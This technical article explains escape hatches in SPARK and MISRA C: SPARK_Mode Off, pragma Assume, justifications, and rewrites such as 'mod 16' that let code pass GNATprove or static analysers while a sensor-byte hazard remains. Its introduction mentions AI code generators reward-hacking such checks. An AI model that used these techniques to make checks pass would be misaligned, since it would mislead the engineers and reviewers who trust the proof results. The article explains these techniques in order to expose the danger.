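# Escape hatches and rule-satisfying code in SPARK and MISRA C

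## Coding rules, the hazards behind them, and the tools that check them

SPARK and MISRA C are restricted forms of the programming languages Ada and C. Engineers use them for software whose failure can injure people, such as the control programs of cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices. Both forbid or limit constructs that tend to go wrong, and engineers rely on tools to find code that breaks these limits. For SPARK the main tool is a prover, which tries to show by logic that certain errors cannot happen. For MISRA C it is usually a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it.

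Code can pass these tools' checks and still be dangerous. SPARK and MISRA C both allow exceptions, mostly for good reasons, but dangerous code can fall under an exception. An engineer can also rewrite code to meet the wording of a rule without removing the danger. The problem now extends to AI code generators, which a developer can train or select by whether their code passes the checks. An optimizer is any process that changes a code generator, or selects among its outputs, to raise a score. When an optimizer raises the score in a way the score's designer did not intend, researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

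### Rules and the reasons behind them

A hazard is a program behaviour that can lead to harm, such as reading outside an array or acting on a corrupt value. A rule's intent is the hazard its writers wanted to prevent. A checker is any tool that accepts or rejects code against rules, such as a prover, static analyser, compiler or test suite, and it can apply only a rule's wording, not its intent.

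C needs such rules because its standard leaves hundreds of behaviours not fully defined. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) describes the industry's response as pragmatic, with the main safety standards requiring or strongly recommending that critical C programs keep to a subset of the language. MISRA C, the most widely used subset, came out of the car industry and first appeared in 1998. The current edition is MISRA C:2025. Parasoft counts 224 guidelines in it and Perforce counts 225, and both companies sell analysers for it.

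MISRA C:2012, the edition that Bagnara and colleagues studied, includes a rationale with each guideline. Rule 9.1 forbids a program to read a local variable before setting it. In an example from Bagnara and colleagues, a function sets a pointer only if an engine is idle but uses the pointer either way. The engine is usually idle, so tests are unlikely to find the fault. When the engine is busy, the pointer holds whatever was already in that memory, and an attacker who controls that value can make the program call a function of their choice.

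Rule 17.2 forbids functions to call themselves, directly or through other functions. Recursion does no harm in itself, and a recursive program with a small, known depth can be perfectly safe. But recursion makes it much harder to work out how much stack memory a program needs, and a stack overflow can be catastrophic. The wording of Rule 9.1 more or less describes its hazard, so code that truly complies is free of it. Code that complies with Rule 17.2 can still overflow the stack if its functions keep large enough arrays there. The further a rule's wording is from the hazard, the easier it is to follow the rule without removing the hazard.

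MISRA (2020), in the document that governs claims of compliance, sorts guidelines by how far a project may depart from them:

- Mandatory: the code may never violate the guideline.
- Required: a violation needs a deviation, which is a documented and authorised exception.
- Advisory: developers follow the guideline as far as is reasonably practical. They identify violations but need no formal deviation.

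A rule's category governs exceptions to it and is a poor guide to its importance. Rule 1.1, which requires the program to obey the syntax and constraints of C, is fundamental to the standard but is not classed as mandatory.

MISRA also separates rules, where the source code contains everything needed to judge compliance, from directives, where a reviewer may also need requirements or design documents. "Run-time failures shall be minimized" is a directive, and a tool alone cannot determine whether code complies with it. Some rules are also undecidable, meaning that no analyser can answer yes or no for every program. Rule 9.1 is an example. Suppose a function declares a variable without giving it a value, passes its address to a second function, and then returns the variable. Whether this violates the rule depends on what the second function does, and its code may be in another file. In such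 cases, the best answer an analyser can give is sometimes "possibly". MISRA also warns that if a tool reports nothing, it has not necessarily found the code compliant.

### From run-time checks to proof obligations

SPARK is meant to guarantee more than this, so its limits are tighter. It restricts pointers and concurrent tasks because, as AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* explains, full support for either would make formal verification infeasible. AdaCore develops GNATprove, the tool that checks SPARK code.

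An Ada compiler inserts checks that raise an exception at run time if they fail. GNATprove tries to show in advance that no check can fail. AdaCore's tutorial *Proof of Program Integrity* uses the example `A (I + J) := P / Q`, where the array A holds natural numbers. This assignment can fail in five ways. I + J can overflow, or it can lie outside the array's bounds. Q can be zero. The division can overflow, but only if P is the smallest integer and Q is −1. The quotient can also be negative, which the array does not accept.

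For each of these checks GNATprove generates a proof obligation, a logical formula that must be true if the check is never to fail. (AdaCore's term is "verification condition".) For the array index the formula has this shape:

facts known at this point ⇒ A'First ≤ I + J ≤ A'Last

A'First and A'Last are the lowest and highest indexes of the array. The known facts come from the types of the variables, the branches that lead to this line, and what the engineers have stated about the inputs. GNATprove then passes the formula to automatic provers and counts the check as proved if one of them shows that the formula holds for all values. Otherwise, the engineer sees a message such as "array index check might fail".

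A contract is what engineers state about a subprogram (a procedure or function). The precondition must hold when a call begins, the postcondition must hold when the call returns, and the data dependencies list the global variables that the subprogram reads and writes. GNATprove turns contracts into proof obligations too.

GNATprove verifies one subprogram at a time. Inside a body, it assumes nothing about the inputs beyond their types and the precondition. At a call, it checks the called subprogram's precondition and then relies on its postcondition, normally without analysing the body. AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* explains that GNATprove assumes the contract when analysing callers and verifies it when analysing the body.

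The tutorial shows the effect with a procedure Increment, which adds 1 to X and has the precondition that X is below the largest integer. GNATprove proves the body. A caller then sets X to the largest integer minus 2, calls Increment, and adds 1 once more. X ends at the largest integer, so nothing can overflow, but GNATprove still warns of an overflow in the second addition. Increment has no postcondition, so GNATprove must allow for any value of X after the call.

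With two exceptions, GNATprove treats a missing precondition or postcondition as True, which every state satisfies. It can analyse a simple local subprogram without a contract as if its code were written at the place of the call. And if a function consists of a single expression, GNATprove uses that expression as the postcondition.

Engineers need the modular method because the provers could not otherwise handle large programs, but the proof of each subprogram then relies on the subprograms it calls meeting their contracts. If GNATprove analyses the whole program, it reports any subprogram that may break its contract. Real programs often mix SPARK with ordinary Ada, C and assembly language. In those programs, according to AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, people have to record what the prover assumes without proof about the unanalysed parts, and verify those assumptions by testing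 or review.

### Five levels of assurance

"Proved in SPARK" can mean quite different things, and AdaCore distinguishes five levels. Each includes the guarantees of the levels below it.

| Level | What the analysis establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code respects the restrictions that define SPARK | Any run-time error, including a read outside an array |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised data and, optionally, no unintended access to global variables | Bad array indices, overflows, divisions by zero |
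| Silver | No run-time errors, except running out of memory | Wrong results that raise no error |
| Gold | Key integrity properties, such as an invariant on critical data | Behaviour that no contract describes |
| Platinum | The code meets its full requirements, written as contracts | Requirements that are themselves mistaken |

AdaCore recommends Silver as the default target for critical software and considers Platinum too expensive for most projects. Silver and Gold use the same GNATprove settings and differ in which properties the engineers have written down, so a clean run alone does not show which of the two a project has reached.

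Once a team reaches Silver by proving the absence of run-time errors, it can compile the program without run-time checks, which makes the code smaller and faster. The checks are redundant if the proof is sound, but if it rests on something false, the team has removed the safeguard that would have caught the error.

### When the checker is wrong about correct code

Some messages are false positives, meaning they flag code that has no fault, so not every message should lead to a correction of the code.

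The tutorial includes a correct function that computes the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers by repeated subtraction. AdaCore tried to prove that its result divides both inputs, using three provers (Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3) with a one-minute limit, but the proof failed. Extra assertions in the code narrowed the problem down to proving that if a number divides both A − B and B, it also divides A. This step is elementary, but automatic provers are bad at handling division, remainders, multiplication of variables, floating-point arithmetic and properties that need mathematical induction.

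AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six possible causes of a failed proof. The code may be wrong, the assertion may be wrong, or a contract may be missing information. GNATprove's model of the language may be too coarse. The prover may have run out of time, or it may not be powerful enough. An engineer often cannot tell which from the message alone. Several remedies can still produce a proof, including a longer time limit, a stronger contract, a call to a lemma, or an interactive prover that a person guides by hand. When these fail or take too much effort, the engineer can add an assumption or a justification, which is a person's recorded reason for accepting a message that the checker still raises.

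Such exceptions are a normal part of the work. AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output* includes a sample results file for a project with 2,025 checks. GNATprove proves 2,006 of them, and the user has justified the other 19, of which 16 are run-time checks. The example comes from a manual rather than a survey of practice, but it shows that a finished project can have justified checks.

Static analysers for MISRA C have the same problem, and MISRA sorts their messages into correct diagnoses, possible violations, false diagnoses, and genuine issues that are not violations. The preferred remedy for a correct diagnosis is to fix the code. An engineer should investigate the other messages and, if the code stays unchanged, record why.

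MISRA and AdaCore differ on how to handle a doubtful message. MISRA remarks that the quickest solution is sometimes to modify the source until the message disappears. AdaCore warns against "pleasing the tools" and tells users to justify the message rather than change a program merely to get fewer messages. AdaCore's advice seems better where safety is at stake, because a justification records a name and a reason that a reviewer can question later, while a cosmetic rewrite leaves ordinary-looking code with no sign that a tool ever flagged it.

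### A sensor byte and a table of gains

Some messages point to real errors. For example, a controller might read one byte from a sensor, a number from 0 to 255, and use it as the index into a table of 16 gains (factors by which the controller multiplies a signal), indexed 0 to 15.

```ada
subtype Byte        is Integer range 0 .. 255;
subtype Table_Index is Integer range 0 .. 15;
type Gain_Table is array (Table_Index) of Positive;

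procedure Select_Gain (Raw : in Byte; Gain : out Positive) is
begin
   Gain := Gains (Raw);   --  array index check might fail
end Select_Gain;
```

`Gains` is a constant table of this type, and other parts of the program call `Select_Gain`. The proof obligation for the index is

0 ≤ Raw ≤ 255 ⇒ 0 ≤ Raw ≤ 15

which is false for 240 of the 256 possible bytes. GNATprove is right to complain. If the sensor breaks and sends 200, a program with run-time checks raises an exception in the middle of its work. A program without them reads memory beyond the end of the table and uses whatever it finds there as a gain.

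The sound fix is to test the range and to treat a byte outside it as a sensor fault:

```ada
procedure Select_Gain
  (Raw : in Byte; Gain : out Positive; Fault : out Boolean) is
begin
   if Raw in Table_Index then
      Gain  := Gains (Raw);   --  index check proved
      Fault := False;
   else
      Gain  := Safe_Gain;
      Fault := True;
   end if;
end Select_Gain;
```

In the first branch, the proof obligation now includes the fact that Raw is between 0 and 15, so the formula is true for every byte. The other branch does not access the table. It reports the sensor failure to the caller and supplies `Safe_Gain`, a value the engineers chose as harmless in that situation.

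Another honest solution is for the engineers to leave the body unchanged and add the precondition that Raw is at most 15. GNATprove would then prove the body and check at each call that the caller has ensured Raw is in range. This moves the test to the callers, and it works as long as GNATprove also analyses them.

### Four ways for a message to disappear

Many other edits remove the message about the index. An engineer can exclude the procedure from proof, tell the prover to assume that Raw is below 16, or justify the message. She can use an unchecked conversion, which reinterprets the bits of a value as another type without checking that the result is valid. She can also force the byte into range by arithmetic, or write a contract that sets no requirements. Four terms distinguish the ways these edits work.

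An escape hatch is a documented feature of a language or tool that exempts code from a check. SPARK's escape hatches include assumptions, justifications, unchecked conversions and exclusion from proof, and MISRA's version is the deviation. An escape hatch works as its designers intended and leaves a visible mark in the source or the project's records.

A rule-satisfying rewrite is a code change after which the checker reports no violation, without any exemption, although the hazard or an equivalent one remains. Suppose the engineer replaces `Gains (Raw)` with `Gains (Raw mod 16)`, which divides the byte by 16 and keeps the remainder. The index now lies between 0 and 15 for every byte, so GNATprove correctly proves the check. The program no longer reads outside the array, but it still acts on corrupt values. If a broken sensor sends 200, the program selects entry 8 and the controller keeps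 working with a meaningless gain.

A vacuous pass is a successful check that establishes nothing of interest, because the property was trivial or its premise could never hold. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. If `Select_Gain` had the precondition that Raw is greater than 255, no byte could satisfy it, and GNATprove could prove every obligation in the body without establishing anything about the table. GNATprove can look for preconditions that are always false, but AdaCore leaves these warnings off by default because each one requires an extra prover call, which takes about a second. AdaCore also cautions that if a function GNATprove has not verified has a postcondition that no result can satisfy, the false premise may invalidate the proofs of every subprogram that calls it.

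If the checker itself has a defect, GNATprove would report the original line as proved even though the check can fail under the tool's own rules. NVIDIA's *Software Tool Usage Analysis*, which applies the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, places GNATprove in the most demanding of the standard's three confidence levels. A bug in the prover could leave faults in the code undetected, and where proof replaces unit tests, little else would be likely to reveal the malfunction. NVIDIA therefore requires a version of GNATprove that is free of false negatives, meaning missed errors. This requirement covers only code that the project has submitted to full analysis, and only if GNATprove's documented assumptions hold, so an error in excluded code does not count as a defect in the tool.

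The terms can overlap. An assumption that is always false is an escape hatch, and every proof that depends on it is a vacuous pass. Safety depends on whether the hazard can still occur on some input after the change, even though the checker reports no problem.

The answer is no with the range test in place, but yes with `mod 16`, since any byte above 15 is an example. For the assumption that Raw is below 16, the answer depends on the sensor, because the source code is the same either way. If the sensor has only four data lines connected and cannot send a number above 15, the assumption is true and the lack of a warning is justified. If the sensor can send 200, the assumption hides the original error.

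## Code excluded from proof with SPARK_Mode Off

GNATprove analyses only the code that engineers identify as SPARK with the SPARK_Mode setting. The rest of the program is ordinary Ada. AdaCore's *Identifying SPARK Code* presents this as a normal way to combine proof of one part of a program with testing of the rest. Excluding code this way is also a very broad escape hatch, because it removes all of GNATprove's checks on that code at once.

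### Where engineers can set SPARK_Mode

Ada programs consist largely of packages, which group related types, variables and subprograms. For SPARK_Mode, a package has four sections:

- the visible part, which other code can use
- the private part, which holds details such as how a type is built
- the declarations in the body, including the code of the subprograms
- the statements in the body, which run once when the program starts

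The first two sections make up the package specification. A subprogram has two sections, its declaration (with the contract) and its body. AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Aspects and Pragmas* explains that the mode applies to a section rather than to the whole package or subprogram, so engineers can set it to On for one section and Off for the next.

If SPARK_Mode is Off for one section of a package or subprogram, it cannot be On for any later section. A subprogram can therefore have a declaration in SPARK and a body outside it, but not the reverse. Programmers also cannot turn analysis back on for a few lines inside a subprogram body that is Off.

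If a subprogram's declaration has SPARK_Mode Off, SPARK code cannot call it, and GNATprove reports an error at any attempt. If only the body is Off, SPARK code can still call the subprogram, and GNATprove continues to prove the callers. The second arrangement is more common, and it may exclude a whole package body or only a few subprograms in it.

Reviewers can find exclusions more easily if the project sets `SPARK_Mode` to On by default. Engineers then have to write `SPARK_Mode => Off` wherever they want an exception, and a text search finds it. If the project sets no default, GNATprove analyses only what engineers have marked On, and an excluded body may have no mark. AdaCore recommends a default of On for programs that are mostly SPARK, and no default for programs with only a little SPARK. In either case, the project file can also exclude whole source files from the analysis, and those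 exclusions appear only in the project file.

The annotations `Skip_Proof` and `Skip_Flow_And_Proof` exclude less than `SPARK_Mode Off`. With `Skip_Proof`, GNATprove still enforces the language restrictions and checks the flow of data, but it proves nothing about run-time errors. With `Skip_Flow_And_Proof`, it enforces only the language restrictions. AdaCore warns that the Silver guarantee, the absence of run-time errors, does not extend to subprograms with either annotation.

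### What GNATprove does at a call

AdaCore illustrates the common arrangement with a procedure `Critical_Action`, which GNATprove analyses, and a procedure `Sub_Action`, whose body it does not. `Sub_Action` sets a variable X and has the postcondition `X = True`. `Critical_Action` calls it and then asserts that X is true. GNATprove handles the call roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the declaration of `Sub_Action` obeys the rules of SPARK.
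2. It determines which global variables the call may read or write. If the contract lists them, GNATprove uses the list. Otherwise it scans the excluded body for variables and makes a cautious estimate, in which every variable that the body writes counts as both an input and an output.
3. It proves that the precondition holds at this call. `Sub_Action` has no precondition, so there is nothing to prove.
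4. It drops what it knew about the variables that the call may change, and assumes the postcondition instead.
5. It analyses the rest of `Critical_Action` with this new fact, and so proves the assertion.

Only step 2 might involve the excluded body, and there GNATprove looks only at which variables the body uses. It never checks the body's statements against the postcondition, so it would still prove the assertion if someone changed the body to set X to false.

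AdaCore leaves it to the user to check that the excluded body behaves like one an engineer could have written in SPARK. If it does not, some or all of the analysis of the SPARK code may be invalid.

### Byte 200 with every caller proved

The table of 16 gains shows what this means in practice. Suppose an engineer adds a function that is meant to turn any sensor byte into a valid index, and excludes its body:

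```ada
function To_Index (Raw : Byte) return Integer with
  Post => To_Index'Result in 0 .. 15;

function To_Index (Raw : Byte) return Integer with
  SPARK_Mode => Off
is
begin
   return Raw;
end To_Index;

procedure Select_Gain (Raw : in Byte; Gain : out Positive) is
begin
   Gain := Gains (To_Index (Raw));   --  index check proved
end Select_Gain;
```

If i stands for the result of the call, the proof obligation for the index is

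0 ≤ i ≤ 15 ⇒ 0 ≤ i ≤ 15

which is trivially true, because the postcondition supplies exactly what the index check needs. The difficult formula belongs to the body of `To_Index`:

0 ≤ Raw ≤ 255 ⇒ 0 ≤ Raw ≤ 15

This is the same false formula that GNATprove could not prove for the original `Select_Gain`. With SPARK_Mode On, GNATprove would report that the postcondition might fail, but with SPARK_Mode Off it never generates the formula. It also assumes the false postcondition when it checks every other caller of `To_Index`, so one excluded line can remove messages throughout a program.

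When the broken sensor sends 200, the program fails just as the original did. It raises an exception if it was built with run-time checks and reads outside the table if it was built without them. The build without checks is now the more likely of the two, because a team that sees every check proved has a reason to remove the run-time checks.

A third kind of build uses the `-gnata` switch, which makes the compiler turn contracts into run-time checks. The program then stops as `To_Index` returns, much closer to the mistake.

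NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation* tells developers to switch run-time checks back on inside every excluded body. This is sensible but would not catch this error. Returning 200 as an Integer breaks no Ada rule, and the check that fails is in `Select_Gain`, which is SPARK code. If the engineer had declared the result as `Table_Index` instead of Integer, the return statement would need its own range check, and NVIDIA's precaution would catch the error.

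### What else GNATprove assumes

A postcondition is only one of the things that GNATprove accepts about excluded code. AdaCore publishes a complete list of assumptions, with 18 headings for programs that are only partly in SPARK. The longest of these entries covers subprograms that SPARK code calls but GNATprove does not analyse. The main points are these:

| Subject | What GNATprove assumes | What can happen if it is false |
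|---|---|---|
| Outputs | They are initialised and valid for their types, unless the declaration allows otherwise | The caller computes with a value outside the cases that GNATprove considered |
| Data dependencies | The body uses no global variables beyond those in its contract | A variable changes between a test and the line that the test protects |
| Aliasing | The body does not make two names refer to the same data in a way SPARK forbids | A write to one variable silently changes another |
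| Termination | Ordinary functions always return, and procedures do so when their contract requires it | The code after the call never runs |
| Exceptions | The body raises only the exceptions in its contract, and none by default | An unexpected exception interrupts the caller |

For an excluded procedure, a wrong data dependency contract can be worse than none, and the mistake can be hard to notice. Suppose a procedure tests that the global variable `Count` is below 100, calls an excluded procedure `Log_Reading`, and then uses `Count` as an index. If the contract of `Log_Reading` lists no global variables, GNATprove assumes that `Count` is still below 100 after the call. If the body actually sets `Count` to 500, any proof that relies on this assumption is invalid. Without a data dependency contract, GNATprove would have found the assignment when it scanned the body, and would not have made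 the assumption.

Proof also assumes that excluded code meets the preconditions of the SPARK subprograms it calls. Suppose the engineers had instead given `Select_Gain` the precondition that Raw is at most 15. GNATprove would check it only at calls from SPARK code. If an excluded main loop called `Select_Gain` with 200, nothing would check the precondition before the program ran, and the body would still count as proved. Excluded callers must also pass initialised and valid inputs, and must not pass the same variable twice where SPARK forbids it.

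Other entries concern code that runs outside any call. When the program starts, an excluded package's start-up code must finish normally, and the package must not change any global variables that SPARK code can see, except its own. Excluded tasks that run at the same time as SPARK code must not interfere with its data. These conditions apply to the whole program, so a reviewer who reads one excluded body at a time may miss a violation. Tools offer little help with most such conditions. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, which uses AdaCore's list as of May 2024, relies on peer review for 13 of its 14 entries on mixed programs.

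GNATprove does not normally flag these assumptions. AdaCore's *Miscellaneous warnings reported by GNATprove* includes four warnings that the tool is guaranteed to issue, none of which covers an assumed postcondition. With the `--assumptions` switch, GNATprove records in its results file which postconditions and other properties of called subprograms still need justification, but it does not currently output the matching assumptions about excluded callers.

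The totals can mislead too. The summary table counts checks as proved, justified or unproved, and an excluded body generates no checks to count. If the team in AdaCore's sample project had excluded the code behind its 19 justified checks, the table would have shown every remaining check as proved. Further down, the results file lists the subprograms GNATprove analysed, so a careful reader can work out what is missing.

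The small open-source tool adacovex, which runs GNATprove and grades the result, reports that all 876 of its own checks are proved and gives itself the highest grade, Platinum, with 56 analysed units. An audit on the same page, dated 22 August 2026, covers 196 units that GNATprove skipped because SPARK_Mode was Off. The exclusions may all be legitimate, and this is only one project's account of itself. But "all checks proved" applies only to the code that GNATprove analysed, and a reader needs both unit counts to know how much of the project that is.

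### Imported C functions

Many Ada programs call functions written in C. GNATprove cannot analyse C, so it treats an imported function much like an excluded body. The engineer could replace the Ada body of `To_Index` with a C function that returns its argument, and GNATprove would prove the same callers for the same reason. A static analyser for MISRA C would find nothing to flag in the return statement, because the range 0 to 15 appears only in the Ada declaration. The program could then pass both tools' checks and still read outside the table.

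The defaults are less cautious for imported code, because there is no Ada body to scan. AdaCore describes what GNATprove assumes when the engineer has not written the relevant part of the contract:

| Missing part | Excluded Ada body | Imported C function |
|---|---|---|
| Data dependencies | A cautious estimate from the body | No global variables read or written |
| Termination of a procedure | It may never return | It always returns |
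| Precondition | Every call is acceptable | Every call is acceptable |
| Postcondition | Nothing beyond the types of the outputs | Nothing beyond the types of the outputs |

AdaCore therefore says users must list the global variables that an imported subprogram uses, mark procedures that may not return, and state any condition that a call must meet (a precondition). Two of the four guaranteed warnings cover the first two omissions, but none covers a missing precondition. For example, if a C function can handle only values up to 15 and its declaration omits this limit, GNATprove accepts a call with 200.

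The right-hand column also applies to Ada code whose body GNATprove does not have, such as code the project file leaves out or code in a library someone else compiled. Moving a procedure to a file outside the analysis can therefore make GNATprove treat it less conservatively than marking it `SPARK_Mode => Off` would.

### Why SPARK allows exclusion

Most control programs must interact with something that no prover can analyse. A network socket relies on the operating system, which is usually written in C. A hardware random number generator depends on physical noise. A sensor's manufacturer may supply its driver only in compiled form. AdaCore's assumptions explicitly allow a contract to represent the state of the operating system, the file system or the hardware, none of which exists as SPARK source code.

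SPARK code can access some devices directly. An engineer can declare a variable at the memory address of a device register and specify that its value may change at any time. GNATprove then analyses the code around it, but still makes assumptions about the values that arrive. This approach is not possible for a socket or a closed driver. A project that banned every excluded body and every import could still prove its calculations, but in many systems it could not get data in or commands out.

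Other exclusions are design choices. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* notes that Ada subprograms outside SPARK can still use features that SPARK forbids. A package can hide a data structure that uses unrestricted pointers in its private part and body, and offer SPARK callers two subprograms to set and get a value. The callers rely on a simple postcondition that the value they get is the one they set. Rewriting the data structure to follow SPARK's pointer rules instead can take a lot of work.

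These uses are legitimate, but their contracts can still be wrong. For example, it is easy to declare a random number generator incorrectly. In SPARK, an ordinary function should have no side effects and depend only on its inputs. If an engineer imports the generator as an ordinary function without parameters or global variables, GNATprove can wrongly prove that two calls return the same number. The engineer has to declare it differently, for example as a procedure that changes external state.

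The safest contract for excluded code states only what the hardware or the outside library can guarantee. For the sensor, an excluded procedure `Read_Sensor` could read the device and output a Byte, with a contract that guarantees only the range 0 to 255, which covers every value a one-byte register can produce. `Select_Gain` then tests the range in SPARK, and GNATprove uses that test to prove the index check. The excluded body could still hang or write to the wrong variable, but a reading of 200 now leads to the fault branch. The original `To_Index` went wrong because its contract stated something that only a test could establish, and there was no test.

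### A later edit that changes no proof

An exclusion can also be correct when the team makes it and become dangerous later. Suppose the excluded body of `To_Index` originally ended with `return Raw / 16;`. This turns every byte into a number from 0 to 15, so the postcondition is true. The team excluded the body because it also calls a logging library that is not in SPARK, and they gave this reason in a comment.

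Two years later, a new sensor arrives that normally sends readings from 0 to 15. The division would turn almost all of these into 0, so an engineer deletes it. Ordinary readings now select the right gains, and the tests pass. But if the new sensor breaks and sends 200, the original error occurs again.

GNATprove reports nothing new. The callers' proof obligations depend on the declaration of `To_Index`, which has not changed, so the formulas and their proofs are the same. The number of exclusions is also the same, so a reviewer who looks only for new uses of `SPARK_Mode => Off` would find none. The comment that justifies this exclusion is still true.

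No input could cause the hazard when the body was excluded from proof. A later edit to ordinary Ada code reintroduced it. Approving an excluded body once is not enough, so someone has to compare the body with its contract again whenever either changes. Tests with contracts enabled can help, but only if one of them sends a byte above 15.

The team could also have excluded less code from proof. AdaCore describes how to move the part that needs an exemption into a small local subprogram. If the team had moved only the call to the logging library, the division would have stayed in SPARK, and GNATprove would have reported a possible postcondition failure when someone deleted the division.

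Changing the contract carries the same risk. Suppose the table shrinks from 16 gains to 8. GNATprove correctly reports that the index in `Select_Gain` may be out of range, and an engineer responds by narrowing the result range in the postcondition of `To_Index` to 0 to 7. GNATprove's messages sometimes suggest completing a postcondition as a possible fix. This is good advice for an analysed function, because GNATprove then has to prove the stronger postcondition from the body. For an excluded function, GNATprove assumes the new postcondition without proving it, so the message disappears even though `To_Index` can still return 12.

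## Assumptions and justified messages that the prover accepts without proof

GNATprove accepts the postcondition of an excluded function without proof. Engineers can also state unproved facts in code that GNATprove does analyse, using pragmas (instructions to the tools in Ada source code). `pragma Assume` makes GNATprove treat a condition as true from that line on, and `pragma Annotate` lets an engineer record why she accepts one of GNATprove's messages. Code that uses either pragma stays in SPARK.

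### Assert and Assume

`pragma Assume` looks almost the same as `pragma Assert`, which states a condition that GNATprove has to prove. To compare them, let A be the condition in the pragma and Q everything that GNATprove still has to prove in the rest of the subprogram. A verifier works backwards from Q to what must hold just before the pragma:

| Statement | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
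| `pragma Assert (A)` | A ∧ Q (A and Q) |
| `pragma Assume (A)` | A ⇒ Q (if A, then Q) |

*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) uses these rules for Boogie, a language that the Dafny verifier translates programs into. GNATprove applies the same logic to its two pragmas.

An assertion requires GNATprove to prove A. GNATprove can then use A to prove Q, but it must still establish both, because A ∧ (A ⇒ Q) is equivalent to A ∧ Q. An assumption requires GNATprove to prove only A ⇒ Q. This is less than it would have to prove without the pragma, since it can ignore every case in which A is false.

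AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas* compares assertions and assumptions about an integer X that could have any value. If a procedure asserts X > 0 twice in a row, GNATprove reports that the first assertion might fail, for example when X is 0, and proves the second. If the procedure assumes X > 0 and then asserts it, GNATprove proves the assertion and reports nothing. In both procedures, GNATprove treats an execution with X = 0 as stopping at the first pragma. It reports this as a failure for the assertion, but not for the assumption, because the user has declared the case impossible. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021) makes the same distinction in a formal semantics, where a false assertion leads to a failure state and a false assumption leads to a separate "magic" state.

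AdaCore's *Statements*, a chapter of the SPARK reference manual, warns that a single incorrect assumption can invalidate any number of proofs, and that the user alone is responsible for making sure assumptions are correct.

### Assumptions that cannot hold

The extreme case is `pragma Assume (False)`. The condition that must hold before the pragma is then False ⇒ Q, which is true for any Q. GNATprove can therefore prove every later check in the subprogram, including an assertion that 1 equals 2. It can also prove the postcondition, whatever it states, and then uses that postcondition when proving the subprogram's callers.

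An assumption of False does not affect earlier checks. If an assertion of P comes before the assumption, the formula is P ∧ (False ⇒ Q), which simplifies to P, so GNATprove still has to prove P. Diffblue's *CProver manual*, which documents a verifier for C, likewise notes that assumptions are never retroactive.

A reviewer would probably notice the word `False`. Two assumptions that each look sensible are harder to spot. Suppose an engineer reads in the sensor's data sheet that only four bits carry the measurement, and assumes that the byte is at most 15. A colleague reads that the sensor sets the top bit, worth 128, in every valid byte, and adds an assumption of his own:

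```ada
pragma Assume (Raw <= 15,  "only four bits carry the measurement");
pragma Assume (Raw >= 128, "the sensor sets the top bit in valid bytes");
Gain := Gains (Raw);            --  index check proved
pragma Assert (Gain = 1_000);   --  assertion proved
```

The formula that GNATprove has to prove is now

Raw ≤ 15 ∧ Raw ≥ 128 ⇒ Q

No number is both at most 15 and at least 128, so the premise is false and GNATprove can prove anything from it. The real sensor sends 133 for a measurement of 5, and the program uses 133 as an index into a table of 16 entries. Both quoted reasons are true, but the first engineer mistakenly treated the measurement and the byte as the same number.

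Almost any test with a valid byte would reveal that mistake, but some contradictions arise only for particular inputs. Tomb and Joshi give the example of a search function that nobody has implemented yet, so Dafny assumes its contract. Under the contract, the function returns a position strictly between a start and an end, and the value there is the one the caller wanted. If the end comes directly after the start, no such position exists. Their caller searches a list containing 42 and 43 for 47, between positions 0 and 1. Dafny then proves that the element found is 45, and by default gives no sign of a problem.

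One way to find contradictions is smoke testing, in which a tool inserts an assertion of False at various points and tries to prove it. If it succeeds, either the specification is inconsistent or the program can never reach that point. According to Tomb and Joshi, the verification tools Boogie, Why3 and Frama-C all offer this. Their own method has the prover report which statements it used in a proof. If the proof did not need the condition it was supposed to establish, the pass was vacuous. GNATprove's optional warnings about impossible preconditions also cover assumptions that are always false, and AdaCore recommends the warnings partly because they can reveal errors in the tool itself.

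These methods detect contradictions, so they cannot find an assumption that is possible but wrong. For example, the assumption "Raw is at most 15" is true for 16 of the 256 possible byte values and contradicts nothing else in `Select_Gain`.

### Byte 200 under an assumption

With that assumption alone, the procedure looks like this:

```ada
procedure Select_Gain (Raw : in Byte; Gain : out Positive) is
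begin
   pragma Assume (Raw <= 15, "the sensor has four data lines");
   Gain := Gains (Raw);   --  index check proved
end Select_Gain;
```

The proof obligation for the index is

0 ≤ Raw ≤ 255 ∧ Raw ≤ 15 ⇒ 0 ≤ Raw ≤ 15

The formula is true for bytes up to 15 because the conclusion is true, and for the other 240 bytes because the premise is false. GNATprove has therefore shown only that the table access is safe if the byte is at most 15, without checking whether it is. If the sensor can send 200, the procedure fails in the same way as the original.

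With the assumption, GNATprove issues no message at all. If the engineer had written `pragma Assert` instead, GNATprove would still have proved the index check, but it would have reported on the preceding line that the assertion might fail.

It also affects code that has nothing to do with the table. Suppose a colleague wants to handle sensor faults and adds a branch between the assumption and the table access:

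```ada
if Raw > 15 then
   Retry_Delay := 1_000 / (200 - Raw);   --  division check proved
end if;
```

If the byte is 200, this divides by zero. GNATprove has to prove Raw ≤ 15 ∧ Raw > 15 ⇒ 200 − Raw ≠ 0, which is true because no value of Raw satisfies the premise. The colleague doubted the assumption enough to write code for when it fails, but GNATprove treats that code as unreachable and so proves every check in it.

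### When the program tests the assumption

GNATprove never tests an assumption, but the program can check it at run time. If an engineer compiles the program with assertions enabled, the program evaluates the condition at the pragma and raises the exception `Assertion_Error` if it is false. The GNAT compiler ignores all assertions by default. The switch `-gnata` enables them for the whole program, and `pragma Assertion_Policy` gives finer control. GCC's *Pragma Assertion_Policy* lists `Assume` as a separate kind of assertion, with its own setting that overrides the switch.

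| Setting for `Assume` | Running program | GNATprove |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not test the condition | Takes it as true |
| `-gnata` or the policy `Check` | Tests it and raises an exception if it is false | Takes it as true |
| `Ignore` | Does not test it, even with `-gnata` | Takes it as true |
| `Disable` | Does not test it | Skips the pragma, so the index message returns |

GNATprove's output is the same for the first three rows, so it does not show whether the delivered program tests its assumptions.

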